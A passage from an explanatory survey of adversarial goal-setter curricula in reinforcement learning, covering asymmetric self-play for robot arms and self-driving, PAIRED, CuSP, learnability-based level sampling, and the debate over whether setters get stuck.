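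They then scaled up to tables with as many as ten objects from ShapeNet, a library of three-dimensional models. The policies now received three camera images as well as the objects' positions, and the setter's turn lasted 250 steps. Training each policy used 256 graphics processors, compared with one in the block experiments.

The test tasks used objects that were not in training. The solver had to set a table with a plate and cutlery, place four chess pieces beside a board, stand five dominoes in a curve, assemble a seven-piece tangram puzzle, and push up to eight household objects into place. Plappert and colleagues ran 100 trials of each task and describe the results on many of the tasks as decent.

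The solver did worst on tasks where small mistakes were hard to undo or the order of moves mattered. In one, it had to trap two balls between cylinders, but the balls rolled away unless it handled them delicately. Another required it to build a rainbow by fitting arches inside one another. With towers of more than three blocks, the solver had partly learned which block to place first but did not generalise to an arbitrary number of blocks.

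### How much the choice of reward mattered

In an appendix, Plappert and colleagues replaced their failure reward with the time-difference reward, scaled by 0.01, and kept the rest of their best configuration. Performance on the block tasks was very similar. They conclude that the simpler reward does not reduce performance in their setting, but they caution that this isn't a direct comparison with the original method of Sukhbaatar and colleagues.

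Another reason for caution is that the two rewards may have been similar in this test. In the standard configuration, the setter's turn always lasts 100 steps. If that was also true here, the setter's reward was 0.01·max(0, t_B − 100), where t_B is the solver's time. The setter would get nothing if the solver succeeded within 100 steps, more if it succeeded slowly, and the most if it ran out of time. That is already close to a failure reward, so similar results would be unsurprising.

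In the original method, the setter can stop early, and its reward favours goals it reaches quickly. This preference may matter little once the solver can copy the setter, because demonstrations let the solver learn from goals far beyond its ability. The test therefore doesn't show which reward works better without cloning. A fair comparison would use a setter that can stop early and test the rewards both with and without cloning.

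### Traffic the setter must survive

A setter that moves a robot arm can't set an unreachable goal, but one that controls other cars can cause a crash that no driver could have avoided. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, therefore requires the setter to drive through its own scenario.

The method first simulates a scene in which the setter controls some of the cars and the solver controls the rest. In a second simulation from the same starting positions, the setter controls every car. Its reward is

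R_setter = C_solver − C_setter + β·realism.

C_solver is the expected number of the solver's cars that collide in the first simulation, and C_setter is the expected number of all cars that collide in the second. The realism term favours driving close to recorded human behaviour, and β sets its weight. If one of the solver's cars collides and the setter demonstrates a way to avoid any collision, the first two terms give 1 − 0 = 1. If one car also collides in the setter's demonstration, they give 0. These terms therefore reward the setter for finding situations it handles better than the solver, much as the time-difference reward favoured goals it could reach faster.

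The setter could still cheat. When it controls every car, its aggressive cars could give way to the car in danger, and then attack when the solver is driving. The researchers use two measures against this:

- They split the setter into an adversary, which controls the aggressive cars, and a demonstrator, which drives the endangered ones and has the same network design as the solver.
- They record the aggressive cars' actions in one simulation and replay them in the other, so that both drivers face the same behaviour.

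The solver trains to avoid collisions and drive realistically, without cloning the demonstrator. It uses a smooth version of the collision penalty, from which it can compute how a small change in steering or acceleration would help. It can therefore learn even when it fails, which is probably why it can do without cloning while the robot arm could not.

The researchers trained on recorded highway traffic and then tested the solver on over 100 hand-designed emergencies, such as cars cutting in or braking hard. These are the collision rates:

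| Training method | Emergencies | Ordinary highway driving |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded driving | 40.41% | 1.88% |
| Imitation with a collision penalty | 26.69% | 0.37% |
| Ordinary self-play among identical policies | 13.65% | 0.99% |
| Adversarial scenarios | 12.65% | 1.42% |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.16% | 0.00% |

The solver also stayed nearly as close to the recorded routes as the imitation policy did, so it didn't avoid collisions just by driving oddly.

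One ablation removed the requirement that the setter survive its own scenario. The solver's collision rate in emergencies fell from 8.78 to 2.14 per cent, but on ordinary highways it rose from zero to 1.75 per cent because the solver had become overcautious and made extreme evasive manoeuvres when nothing was wrong. Testing only in emergencies would have missed this harm. Removing the realism term instead raised the collision rate in emergencies to 18.62 per cent, because the setter's scenarios had become too extreme to be useful.

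The researchers also tracked the setter's reward during training, leaving out realism. It stayed flat while the solver kept getting better, because each improvement in one policy offset the other's. When they froze the solver, the setter's reward rose steadily, but the setter ended up a worse driver than when the solver kept learning. So a rising setter reward is a poor measure of the pair's progress.

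The trained setter could also produce scenarios for other driving systems. A planner that detects surrounding vehicles from laser scans reached its destination safely in 92.6 per cent of emergencies after training on these scenarios, compared with 83.1 per cent after training on adversarial ones and 40.2 per cent after training on highway recordings alone. A second planner, which predicts which areas will be occupied instead of tracking individual vehicles, avoided all collisions but completed only 64.2 per cent of the emergencies. On ordinary highways it covered about 62 per cent of the expert's distance. All these tests were run in simulation.

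Later work with ordinary self-play supports the case for a separate setter. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data, and found that the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The Waabi researchers had predicted this problem, expecting that cars that all share one objective would learn to accommodate each other and that difficult situations would become rare.

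### Moving to physical robots

Plappert and colleagues worked only in simulation, where resetting the table is easy, and planned to transfer the solver to a physical arm later.

Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues had already used the time-difference reward in a similar way in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (2020). They used two small arms, one that reached for points and one that pushed a puck. The setter acted in a standard simulation, while the solver had to reach the same goal in a version with altered friction or motor strength. The setter's reward also trained the part of the system that chose these alterations, so the goals and the physics became harder together.

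Raparthy and colleagues then ran four trained policies for each task on the physical arms, with 25 trials per policy and no further training. Policies trained with the combined curriculum were more accurate and consistent than those trained with either random changes to the physics or self-play over goals alone. Self-play alone sometimes transferred poorly, so learning a wide range of goals in one simulator isn't necessarily enough to prepare a solver for a real arm.

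Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, built directly on the OpenAI method. They kept the cloning and still rewarded the setter with 1 for a valid goal and 5 more if the solver failed, but the solver had to match only an object's position. Their solver combined four basic movement policies. After self-play, they froze these policies and trained another network to combine them for each new task.

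Their table of success rates shows where the self-play solver generalises and where it doesn't. The last column is an ordinary network trained from scratch on each task with the relabelling of Andrychowicz and colleagues:

| Task | Reused skills | Self-play solver alone | Relabelling from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger work area | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Target always in the air | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
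| Sphere instead of a cube | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Gripper locked shut | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Wall in the way | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target inside a box | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The self-play solver had no further training on these tasks, which put it at a disadvantage. It still handled new positions and a new shape well, but failed when it had to get past a wall or push with a closed gripper, which it hadn't done in self-play. A solver that generalises to unfamiliar goals, as in the OpenAI experiments, won't necessarily generalise to a changed environment. The reused skills helped with the obstacles but were less useful with a locked gripper, because self-play had mostly taught the arm to grasp.

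Jansonnie and colleagues tested two of the tasks on a physical Franka arm without further training. In the larger work area, the arm succeeded in 83 per cent of 103 trials, the same rate as in simulation. With a wall in the way, the rate fell from 98 per cent in simulation to 59 per cent in 36 trials, often because the arm hit the wall, which the sparse reward had never penalised. The researchers also had to keep the gripper from pressing into the table, and they used a motion-capture system to supply the object's position. These results are good evidence that skills from failure-based self-play can transfer to a real arm, though only with one object and in a carefully measured workspace.

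More recent systems have moved away from training a setter with rewards. *RoboACE* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to choose practice tasks for a simulated arm, and revises the agents' prompts and tools while leaving the models' weights fixed. One side of the system looks for tasks that expose weaknesses, and the other revises how the robot carries them out. The system checks whether a proposed scene is physically possible and whether the objects are within reach, but not whether the robot can complete the whole task, which a setter would have shown by doing the task itself.

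On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters familiar manipulation tasks, the success rate of Zhao and colleagues' system rose from 59.0 to 74.0 per cent. The gain on the original LIBERO benchmark was larger, from 63.5 to 99.0 per cent, but the robot's motor controller alone scored 96.9 per cent there. Much of that gain therefore came from correcting an agent that had initially made the controller perform worse.

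Physical robots have also learned from ordinary competitive self-play. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a robot policy that learned soccer in simulation by playing against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), the company says the policy played in the real world after drills based on human movement and then more than 140 years of simulated practice. Both sides have the same task, so neither sets goals for the other.

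Copying solutions to failed tasks has been developed further on physical robots than rewarding the setter for failures. In *RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a policy attempts a set of tasks, and a coding agent searches for solutions to the ones it fails by writing programs, studying a demonstration, or combining programs with the policy. The policy then trains on the solutions that work. Where a failed attempt and a solution start from the same state, it also learns to prefer the successful actions to its own. The cloning loss in the OpenAI method trained the solver on the setter's successful actions but did not use the solver's own failed attempts.

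With this method, the policy's success rate on LIBERO-PRO rose from 11.0 to 84.1 per cent over eight rounds. Liu and colleagues then used the programs developed in simulation to collect 120 demonstrations on a physical robot, the Unitree G1-D. A policy trained on these succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent for one trained on 200 human demonstrations. Using the programs and policy together raised the success rate to 95.0 per cent.

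## Paying the setter for the gap between two solvers

The robot arm could learn from failed goals because the setter had already reached them all. A setter that names goals or builds environments doesn't prove that the tasks can be solved, and if it is rewarded when the solver fails, it does best by choosing impossible ones. One remedy is to have a second solver attempt the same task and reward the setter for the difference between the two results. The setter then gets no reward for impossible tasks, because both solvers fail, or for trivial ones, because both succeed.

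### Regret and how a second solver estimates it

The difference between the solvers serves as an estimate of regret, which is the best possible return on a task minus the return the solver gets. For a policy π and a task θ,

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U is the expected return and π*_θ is the best policy for that task. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. If the best policy always reaches a goal and the solver reaches it 30 per cent of the time, the solver's regret is 0.7. For a point inside a wall, the regret is 0 − 0 = 0. Regret is therefore highest on tasks that are hard but solvable, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out.

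Nobody knows the best policy for a newly generated maze, so the second solver stands in for the best policy. If that solver succeeds 40 per cent of the time on the goal above, the estimated regret is only 0.1. If both solvers always fail on a solvable task, the estimate is zero, just as for an impossible task.

### PAIRED

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, PAIRED. Its setter builds an environment for two solvers. The protagonist is the solver its designers want to train, and the antagonist is the second solver. Both make several attempts, and the setter receives

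R_setter = (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return).

Taking the antagonist's best attempt made the reward less noisy. The antagonist also benefits from a larger gap, so it forms a team with the setter against the protagonist.

In the navigation experiments, the setter places the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls on a 13 by 13 grid. The solvers see only a 5 by 5 patch of it. A solver earns 1 − 0.9M/T for reaching the goal at step M of a possible T, and 0 if it doesn't reach it.

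This bonus for speed gives the setter a reason to start with easy mazes. Suppose T is 250 and the protagonist fails in two mazes. If the antagonist solves one in 25 steps and the other in 150, the setter earns 0.91 for the easier maze and 0.46 for the harder one. Like the time-difference reward, PAIRED favours the easiest task that the solver can't yet do.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if the setter and antagonist jointly play their best response to the protagonist, and the protagonist plays its best response to them, then the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret. They also prove that a policy with the lowest worst-case regret succeeds on every solvable task under two conditions. Some single policy must be able to do so, and the rewards for success must differ from one another by less than the gap between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure,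 as must the rewards for failure.

The paper's own maze reward does not meet this condition. Successes earn between 0.1 and 1 and failures earn 0, so two successes can differ by 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. A policy could therefore lower its worst-case regret by getting faster in short mazes and giving up on a very long one.

The proofs also don't show that training reaches the equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) consider this unlikely when both setter and solver are neural networks.

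Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random placement and with a minimax setter, which earns more the lower the solver's return. They then tested the solvers in mazes designed by people. The two hardest gave these success rates:

| Test environment | PAIRED | Minimax setter | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from ten trials with each of five trained solvers, so 18 per cent means nine successes in 50. PAIRED has a clear lead, but its solvers still failed most of the time. All the methods did well in environments with few walls.

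The minimax setter was not rewarded for keeping its mazes solvable. The same problem arose with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, where the setter applied extra forces to the joints. Once the minimax setter could use its full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero. PAIRED kept the task feasible, and the robot trained with it performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction.

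PAIRED still needs some solvable mazes at the start. In another version, the setter chose what to put on each tile of the grid in turn. The shortest route through the mazes the solvers completed averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained setter of this kind produces mostly impossible mazes, which leave both solvers with nothing to learn from and the setter with no reward.

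### The time-difference reward as a regret estimate

Asymmetric self-play makes a similar comparison with one network fewer, because the setter also does the antagonist's job. Let t* be the shortest possible time for a task. Measured in steps, the solver's regret is t_B − t*. The setter cannot beat the shortest time, so t_A ≥ t*, and therefore

t_B − t_A ≤ t_B − t*.

Before scaling, the time-difference reward is thus a lower bound on the solver's regret. If the best time is 8 steps, the setter takes 12 and the solver takes 20, the regret is 12 (20 − 8) and the setter earns 8 (20 − 12). The 4-step difference comes from the setter's inefficiency, and the setter would earn the full 12 if it found the 8-step route. The bound still holds when negative rewards are set to zero, because regret is never negative. It also holds when the solver times out, because t_B then counts only the steps available,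 which is fewer than the solver needed.

The bound is guaranteed only when both players face the same task, as they do in the reset game. It can fail in the reverse game. If the setter rolls down a hill in 5 steps and the fastest way back up takes 30, the setter earns a reward of 25 even though a perfect solver has no regret.

Other setter rewards also measure a gap in performance between two agents. In the driving experiments, the setter's reward included the solver's collisions minus the setter's own, which estimates regret in crashes. Plappert and colleagues reward the setter when the solver fails to reach a goal that the setter has already reached. If the setter's success counts as 1 and the solver succeeds with probability p, the gap is 1 − p, which is the solver's failure rate.

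### Two setters and two solvers

*It Takes Four to Tango* applies regret to goals instead of whole environments. Its method, CuSP (Curriculum Self-Play), addresses a weakness in PAIRED. If the antagonist forgets how to reach a goal, the gap between the solvers shrinks, and the setter has less reason to choose that goal again. CuSP therefore trains two solvers, A and B, and gives each a friendly setter:

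- Setter A earns R_A(g) − R_B(g).
- Setter B earns R_B(g) − R_A(g).

Here R_A(g) and R_B(g) are the two solvers' returns on goal g. If solver A gets 0.8 and solver B gets 0.3, setter A gets a reward of 0.5 and setter B gets -0.5. In each round, each setter names a goal. Each solver practises its friendly setter's goal, which it can probably reach, and then the other setter's, which will probably be harder.

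The setters learn with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience. Each setter maximises its expected regret reward plus an entropy bonus, α·H, where H measures how spread out its choices are.

The setters also store past goals with their regrets. The regrets go out of date as the solvers learn, and retrying every goal would take a lot of compute, so CuSP estimates the current gap from the solvers' critics, the networks that predict their returns. It then replaces the stored regret with β·old + (1 − β)·new. With β = 0.1, a stored regret of 0.5 and a new estimate of 0.1 give 0.14. If solver B forgets a goal that solver A still reaches, the estimate rises and setter A is more likely to choose that goal again.

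### CuSP against its rivals

The researchers tested CuSP on five simulated control tasks: moving a point around walls, walking to a position, reaching with a ball, tossing a ball, and picking up and moving a block. They ran each method three times and tested the solvers on goals from a wider or different range than in training. The walker, for example, trained on targets up to 10 units away and was tested on targets 10 to 20 units away.

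CuSP generally matched or beat Goal GAN, asymmetric self-play with cloning, and random goals. Its clearest advantage was in walking, where it was the only method to reach a target far to the right. It was also faster at learning to get behind the walls and toss the ball upwards.

Among the rival methods, Goal GAN was strong in navigation and reaching, where most goals are about equally hard, but struggled with walking and tossing. Random goals worked well for navigation and manipulation when the test goals were also random. This is not very surprising, since the training area in the navigation task was a square with sides of 0.5, and the test area was the same square enlarged to 0.6. If the test goals came from the whole of the larger square, about 69 per cent of them lay inside the training area.

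Asymmetric self-play did poorly, which the researchers attribute to the number of attempts the setter needed to learn to explore. But they had changed the method considerably, replacing the solver's PPO algorithm with soft actor-critic, which helped it, and giving the setter the negative of the solver's reward at every step because the original failure reward had worked worse in their tasks. The main comparison therefore doesn't test OpenAI's setter reward. The learning curves also count rounds, and a CuSP round contains four attempts, so they don't show all the attempts added by training a second solver.

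CuSP's results depended on more than regret. On the tossing task, a single setter with only PAIRED's reward did badly, and adding the second setter helped slightly. The solver needed the entropy bonus and the updated store of goals to reach a high success rate. In walking, however, removing the entropy bonus seemed to help.

Four of the five tasks also penalised distance from the goal at every step. With this penalty, one of the setters can still earn a reward for an impossible goal, because one solver may end up closer to it than the other. CuSP still worked fairly well with impossible goals. When the researchers added an impossible third coordinate to the goals in the reaching task, its performance fell less than that of Goal GAN or random goals.

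### The case for learnability

Much of the work after PAIRED dropped both the second solver and the learned setter. In prioritised level replay (PLR), a program generates random levels, where a level is one version of the environment, such as a particular maze. It scores each level from the solver's attempts and keeps the high-scoring ones for more practice. ACCEL also makes small random changes to those levels. Both methods usually estimate regret with one of two scores:

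- **Maximum Monte Carlo:** the best return the solver has ever had on the level, minus the return it now predicts.
- **Positive value loss:** the average amount by which the solver does better than it predicted, counting the other steps as zero.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that these scores do not track regret. They built JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal through an 11 by 11 metre area, using distance readings from a laser scanner. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the solver's success rate, p, but did not correlate with learnability, p(1 − p). Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but varied so much that it also gave high scores to levels the solver had mastered.

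Their proposed alternative, Sampling for Learnability, scores levels directly by p(1 − p). They justify this score as the chance of a success to learn from, p, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − p. In JaxNav, the method runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, trains on those for 50 updates, then repeats the search.

The levels that the methods stored differed greatly. These are averages over training, and the highest possible learnability is 0.25:

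| Method and score | Solver's success rate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

PLR and ACCEL thus spent most of their practice on levels the solver could already complete.

To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each trained solver on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on the levels where it did worst. With a single robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst levels. It also beat the existing methods with four robots and in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds with varying rules. In MiniGrid, most methods were about equal on the usual hand-designed mazes, and Sampling for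 Learnability did better only on the worst levels.

The search for levels took little time because the simulator runs thousands of copies at once. Single-robot training took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR. The search would be impractical on a single physical robot because running 5,000 levels for 2,000 steps of a tenth of a second each would take more than 11 days, and the method repeats the search every 50 updates.

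### What this implies for failure rewards

Rutherford and colleagues also tested an oracle that scored levels by 1 − p and drew only from levels known to be solvable. It was the only method that matched Sampling for Learnability on both the worst levels and the hand-designed maps of single-robot JaxNav. When they applied the same score to ordinary random levels, it did poorly, because it favoured the unsolvable ones. The two scores compare as follows:

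| Success rate p | 1 − p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The scores disagree most at p = 0, where 1 − p is highest and learnability is zero. A success rate of zero can mean that a level is impossible or just too hard for now, and the oracle had already removed the impossible levels.

A setter that earns 1 for each failure receives 1 − p on average. This reward is a good stand-in for regret only if something else ensures that the task is solvable, as the setter's own success does in the OpenAI method.

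But when the reward is sparse, a goal being solvable isn't enough for a robot to learn from it. The JaxNav robot also received small rewards for moving closer to its goal, so it could learn from failed attempts. The OpenAI arm had no such reward and needed cloning. The oracle's result therefore only weakly supports failure rewards in tasks with sparse rewards.

A compromise is to score a level 1 − p if the solver has succeeded at least once and 0 otherwise. Rutherford and colleagues found that this did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but performed poorly in XLand-MiniGrid. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses the same formula to choose problems for language models. With eight attempts, a problem the model solves once scores 0.875 and one it never solves scores 0, so a single lucky success can move a problem from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

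The criticism in *No Regrets* concerns regret estimates based on one solver, and its experiments did not include PAIRED. PAIRED's estimate can in fact be very close to learnability. Suppose the two solvers have the same success rate p, a success is worth 1, and the antagonist makes two independent attempts. Its best return is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so the setter's expected reward is

1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p).

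With more attempts, the reward is larger and peaks at a lower success rate p, but it is still zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

### Replies and follow-ups

Monette and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *No Regrets*, tested regret in MiniGrid, where a program can calculate it exactly by working out the best possible return for each maze. Their setter keeps a probability for each stored level and raises the probabilities of levels with higher scores, with an entropy bonus to keep some variety. They proved that a simplified version of the method converges to a locally optimal policy when the score is regret, but they have no such proof for learnability.

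With exact regret, the method was far more robust on the worst MiniGrid levels than every alternative, including its own version with learnability. In XLand-MiniGrid, where Monette and colleagues had to estimate regret, learnability gave the best results. Together with the oracle's success, this suggests that the main problem is the estimates, not regret itself. They also extended learnability beyond tasks with two outcomes by measuring how much the solver's returns vary on a level and favouring levels with close to average returns.

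Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, tried to improve the estimates by adding to positive value loss the error of a model that predicts what the solver will observe next. They also favour levels where practice seems to make other levels easier. In MiniGrid mazes, their solver's average success rate was 22 per cent higher in relative terms than ACCEL's after the same number of updates, though training took 6 per cent longer.

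Learnability has its own weakness when useful levels are rare. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added a key and a locked door to the mazes, but the solver needs the key in only a few of the random mazes. Sampling for Learnability did poorly on these mazes. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final result of an attempt may contain too little information to identify the useful levels.

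Their own score compares the result of the whole attempt with the best result the solver's value estimates predicted at any point along the way, so it is high when the solver seemed to be in a good position and then did badly. Because value estimates can be too optimistic, they set the score to zero for any level the solver has never completed. PLR did extremely poorly in the key mazes with either of the older scores, but with this one it was the best of the replay methods.

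Mead and colleagues also returned to a learned setter. They explain that setters like PAIRED's usually do worse than replay because they make a long series of choices for a single reward at the end and their levels lack variety. Their own setter builds each part of the maze only when the solver is about to see it, so the setter can be rewarded throughout the attempt. It beat the replay methods in the key mazes, and its lead grew when the training mazes expanded from 13 by 13 tiles to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Training took about four times as long.

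Learnability is still used despite these results. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose levels, citing the findings of Rutherford and colleagues. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses it to measure how much a solver could learn from a level.

Regret and learnability can both be misleading when the solver cannot see enough to do better. For example, the goal may lie on either side of a fork, with only enough time to try one. The best policy for each level always succeeds, but a solver that has to guess succeeds half the time. Its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains, and its learnability stays at 0.25, the highest possible value.

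## Whether a goal setter gets stuck

A setter that earns more when the solver does worse has to keep finding new goals, because the solver keeps learning the old ones. In their reverse-curriculum paper, Florensa and colleagues argue that the setter in asymmetric self-play often gets stuck. It may stop moving on to harder goals, or keep finding harder goals but only in one direction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues concede the second problem but dispute the main argument for the first.

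### A curriculum of starting states

Reverse curriculum generation keeps the goal fixed and changes where the solver starts. Training begins right beside the goal, for example with a key already in its lock, and works outwards:

1. Take the starting states from which the solver currently succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time.
2. Run random actions from these states, 50 steps at a time, until there are 10,000 new states.
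3. Pick 200 of the new states, add 100 good starts from earlier rounds, and train the solver from all of them.
4. Keep the starts that fall in the band and repeat.

The method finds new starts through random movement, so it doesn't need a learned setter. It requires a simulator that can place the robot in any state, and a task where random actions can lead from the goal to the starts and back.

Florensa and colleagues tested the reverse curriculum on a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to slide a ring down a peg or turn a key in a lock. When starting positions were drawn uniformly, the arm succeeded about 10 per cent of the time with the ring and 2 per cent with the key, and only when it started very close to the finished position. With the reverse curriculum, it also succeeded from many distant starts.

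Asymmetric self-play can address the same kind of problem. The setter starts at the goal and moves away, and the solver has to get back. In a G-shaped maze, a point agent learned faster with self-play than with uniformly sampled starts, but then it stalled, having learned to reach the goal from at most 40 per cent of the starting states.

### How the reward can vanish

Florensa and colleagues explain part of this failure with an artificial solver that can return to the goal from anywhere within a certain radius, in a time proportional to the distance, and always fails from further away. After ten rounds of training, the setter had learned to stop just outside the radius, where its reward was highest. The researchers then enlarged the radius. The setter kept going to the same place, where it now received no reward, and never found the new boundary.

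Suppose the radius is 2 metres, the setter covers 0.05 metres per step, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The setter walks 2.1 metres in 42 steps. The solver uses the remaining 158 steps without getting back, so the setter's reward, before scaling, is 158 − 42 = 116. If the radius then grows to 3 metres and the solver covers 0.1 metres per step, the solver returns in 21 steps and the setter gets max(0, 21 − 42) = 0. The setter would earn 76 by walking 3.1 metres, but it can learn this only by trying that walk. Every shorter walk earns 0, so the setter gets no reward signal from those attempts to change its behaviour.

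Allowing negative rewards would make things worse. The setter would get −21 for stopping at 2.1 metres and −10 for stopping at 1 metre, so it would learn to stay closer to the goal.

The argument holds only if the solver is at least as fast as the setter. If the solver covered only 0.04 metres per step, the setter would earn a reward of 10 at 2 metres and 12 at 2.4 metres, so it would have a reason to keep moving outwards.

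Their explanation also involves the setter's network. In continuous control, a policy usually draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. If going left and going right are equally good, a policy with discrete actions can choose each half the time. A Gaussian policy has to centre on one side or between the two, where most of its actions barely move the point. Florensa and colleagues found that the setter tended to settle on one direction.

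### The reply

Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied in a footnote that the analysis depends on a sudden jump in the solver's ability relative to the setter's, which they consider unlikely in practice. The footnote is about the same group's Goal GAN paper, but the published version of that paper cites the reverse-curriculum paper for the limitations of self-play, so the reply almost certainly concerns the same demonstration.

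The numbers above show how much depends on the size of the jump. Suppose the setter's stopping points vary around 2.1 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres:

| New radius | Chance that an attempt ends beyond it | Expected number in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 metres | 31% | 31 |
| 2.5 metres | 2.3% | 2 |
| 3 metres | about 3 in a million | 0 |

If the radius grows by 0.2 metres, nearly a third of the setter's attempts still earn a reward, so it can follow the boundary outwards, but it gets stuck if the radius grows by a metre. The reply is therefore right that the demonstration proves little unless real solvers improve in large jumps.

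But neither side measured how large the jumps are. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' dark maze, the setter did move on to harder goals, and with their swimming worm, the setter stopped in different places as the solver mastered the earlier ones. However, large jumps are plausible, because a robot that learns to turn one corner may suddenly be able to reach a whole corridor.

The reply also doesn't explain the maze result, because the solver there was learning normally. That result is good evidence that self-play can stall, but only weak evidence of the cause. The setter had a Gaussian policy and always started from the same place, so a preference for one direction might account for much of the 40 per cent. Starting from many places would have given the solver more varied practice even if the setter always went the same way.

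Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge the preference for one direction in their worm experiment and attribute it to the setter's objective. Because the setter maximises its average reward, it can keep returning to the single hardest thing for the solver and gains nothing by covering everything else the solver finds hard. They suggest training several setters with a penalty for behaving alike, or giving the setter an objective that encourages variety.

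### A setter stuck in a corner

An ablation in *It Takes Four to Tango*, the paper that introduced CuSP, gives better evidence on the first problem. The researchers trained a setter and solver to move a point that started in the centre of an area. In the version with the failure reward, the setter's goals converged on a single corner over the first 1,000 episodes and stayed there. The solver learned to reach that corner but did poorly on other goals.

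This is very close to what Florensa and colleagues predicted, and it happened without anyone artificially improving the solver. The setter was rewarded for the solver's failures, so this doesn't show that the time-difference reward would have led to the same result. But both rewards are zero for any goal the solver has mastered, so neither guides the setter if every goal it tries is that easy.

In another version, the solver's reward at each step was minus its distance from the goal, and the setter received the negative of that reward, which is the distance itself. The setter's goals became more varied, probably because its reward still differs between goals after the solver has mastered them. If a solver covers 0.1 metres per step, the setter's rewards add up to 5.5 for a goal 1 metre away and 21 for a goal 2 metres away. The setter therefore always gains by choosing more distant goals.

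The dense reward keeps the setter moving, but it measures difficulty less accurately because the setter also gets a large reward for distant goals that the solver can already reach easily. It also may not have kept the setter from getting stuck in a maze. After 500 rounds in an area with obstacles, self-play's goals had clustered against the walls, which the researchers attribute to the setter's limited ability to explore.

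### Which remedies fit which cause

**Discrete actions** let the setter choose between several directions but don't reward it for varying its choice. The worm's setter had discrete actions and still favoured one direction.

**Entropy bonuses** reward randomness. If a setter sets goals by acting, the usual bonus randomises its individual steps, which often cancel out, as the random setter's steps did in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' hallway. The worm's setter had a small bonus of this kind. The bonus helps more if the setter names a goal in a single output, because it then spreads out the goals themselves.

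The CuSP paper tested this kind of setter on an artificial landscape where the reward was flat except for one small peak. Soft actor-critic, which includes an entropy bonus, found the peak. PPO and Adam, a standard optimiser, got stuck on the flat part. When the peak moved slowly across the landscape, soft actor-critic fell behind unless the rewards it had stored for old goals were kept up to date. So a setter that learns from old records can fall behind the solver even when the solver changes gradually.

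In the tossing task used to test CuSP, a single setter with PAIRED's regret reward and no entropy bonus proposed goals only in the corners, while the full CuSP method spread its goals much more widely. Rewarding a setter for the performance gap between two solvers therefore doesn't by itself prevent it from getting stuck.

**Past opponents**, which Plappert and colleagues used in a fifth of their games, mainly protect against forgetting. They could even keep a setter stuck. If the setter in the example above plays a fifth of its games against the old solver, which still fails at 2.1 metres, it earns 0.2 × 116 ≈ 23 on average for continuing to set goals at that distance.

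**Demonstrations** help the solver with hard goals but don't help the setter find new ones. The solver copied the setter's demonstrations in every version of the corner experiment, including the one that got stuck. Copying might even make sudden jumps more common, because the solver can learn a skill as soon as the setter demonstrates it.

Plappert and colleagues' setter did keep finding harder goals with a failure reward. Their objects started in random positions, and the setter could build on its earlier goals within an episode. Both differences from the corner experiment probably made its goals more varied, but nobody has tested which of them mattered.

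### Generators can get stuck too

Aiming for goals of intermediate difficulty doesn't guarantee that a goal setter won't get stuck. In the area with obstacles, Goal GAN's goals stayed mostly along the outer border, and the CuSP researchers concluded that it was choosing mostly difficult goals. They suspect that its discriminator has trouble learning which goals are feasible when some directions are much harder than others. Racanière and colleagues had found that their version of Goal GAN chose goals that were too easy in their colour tasks. Both comparisons used adapted versions of the method, but they suggest that its estimates of difficulty are unreliable.

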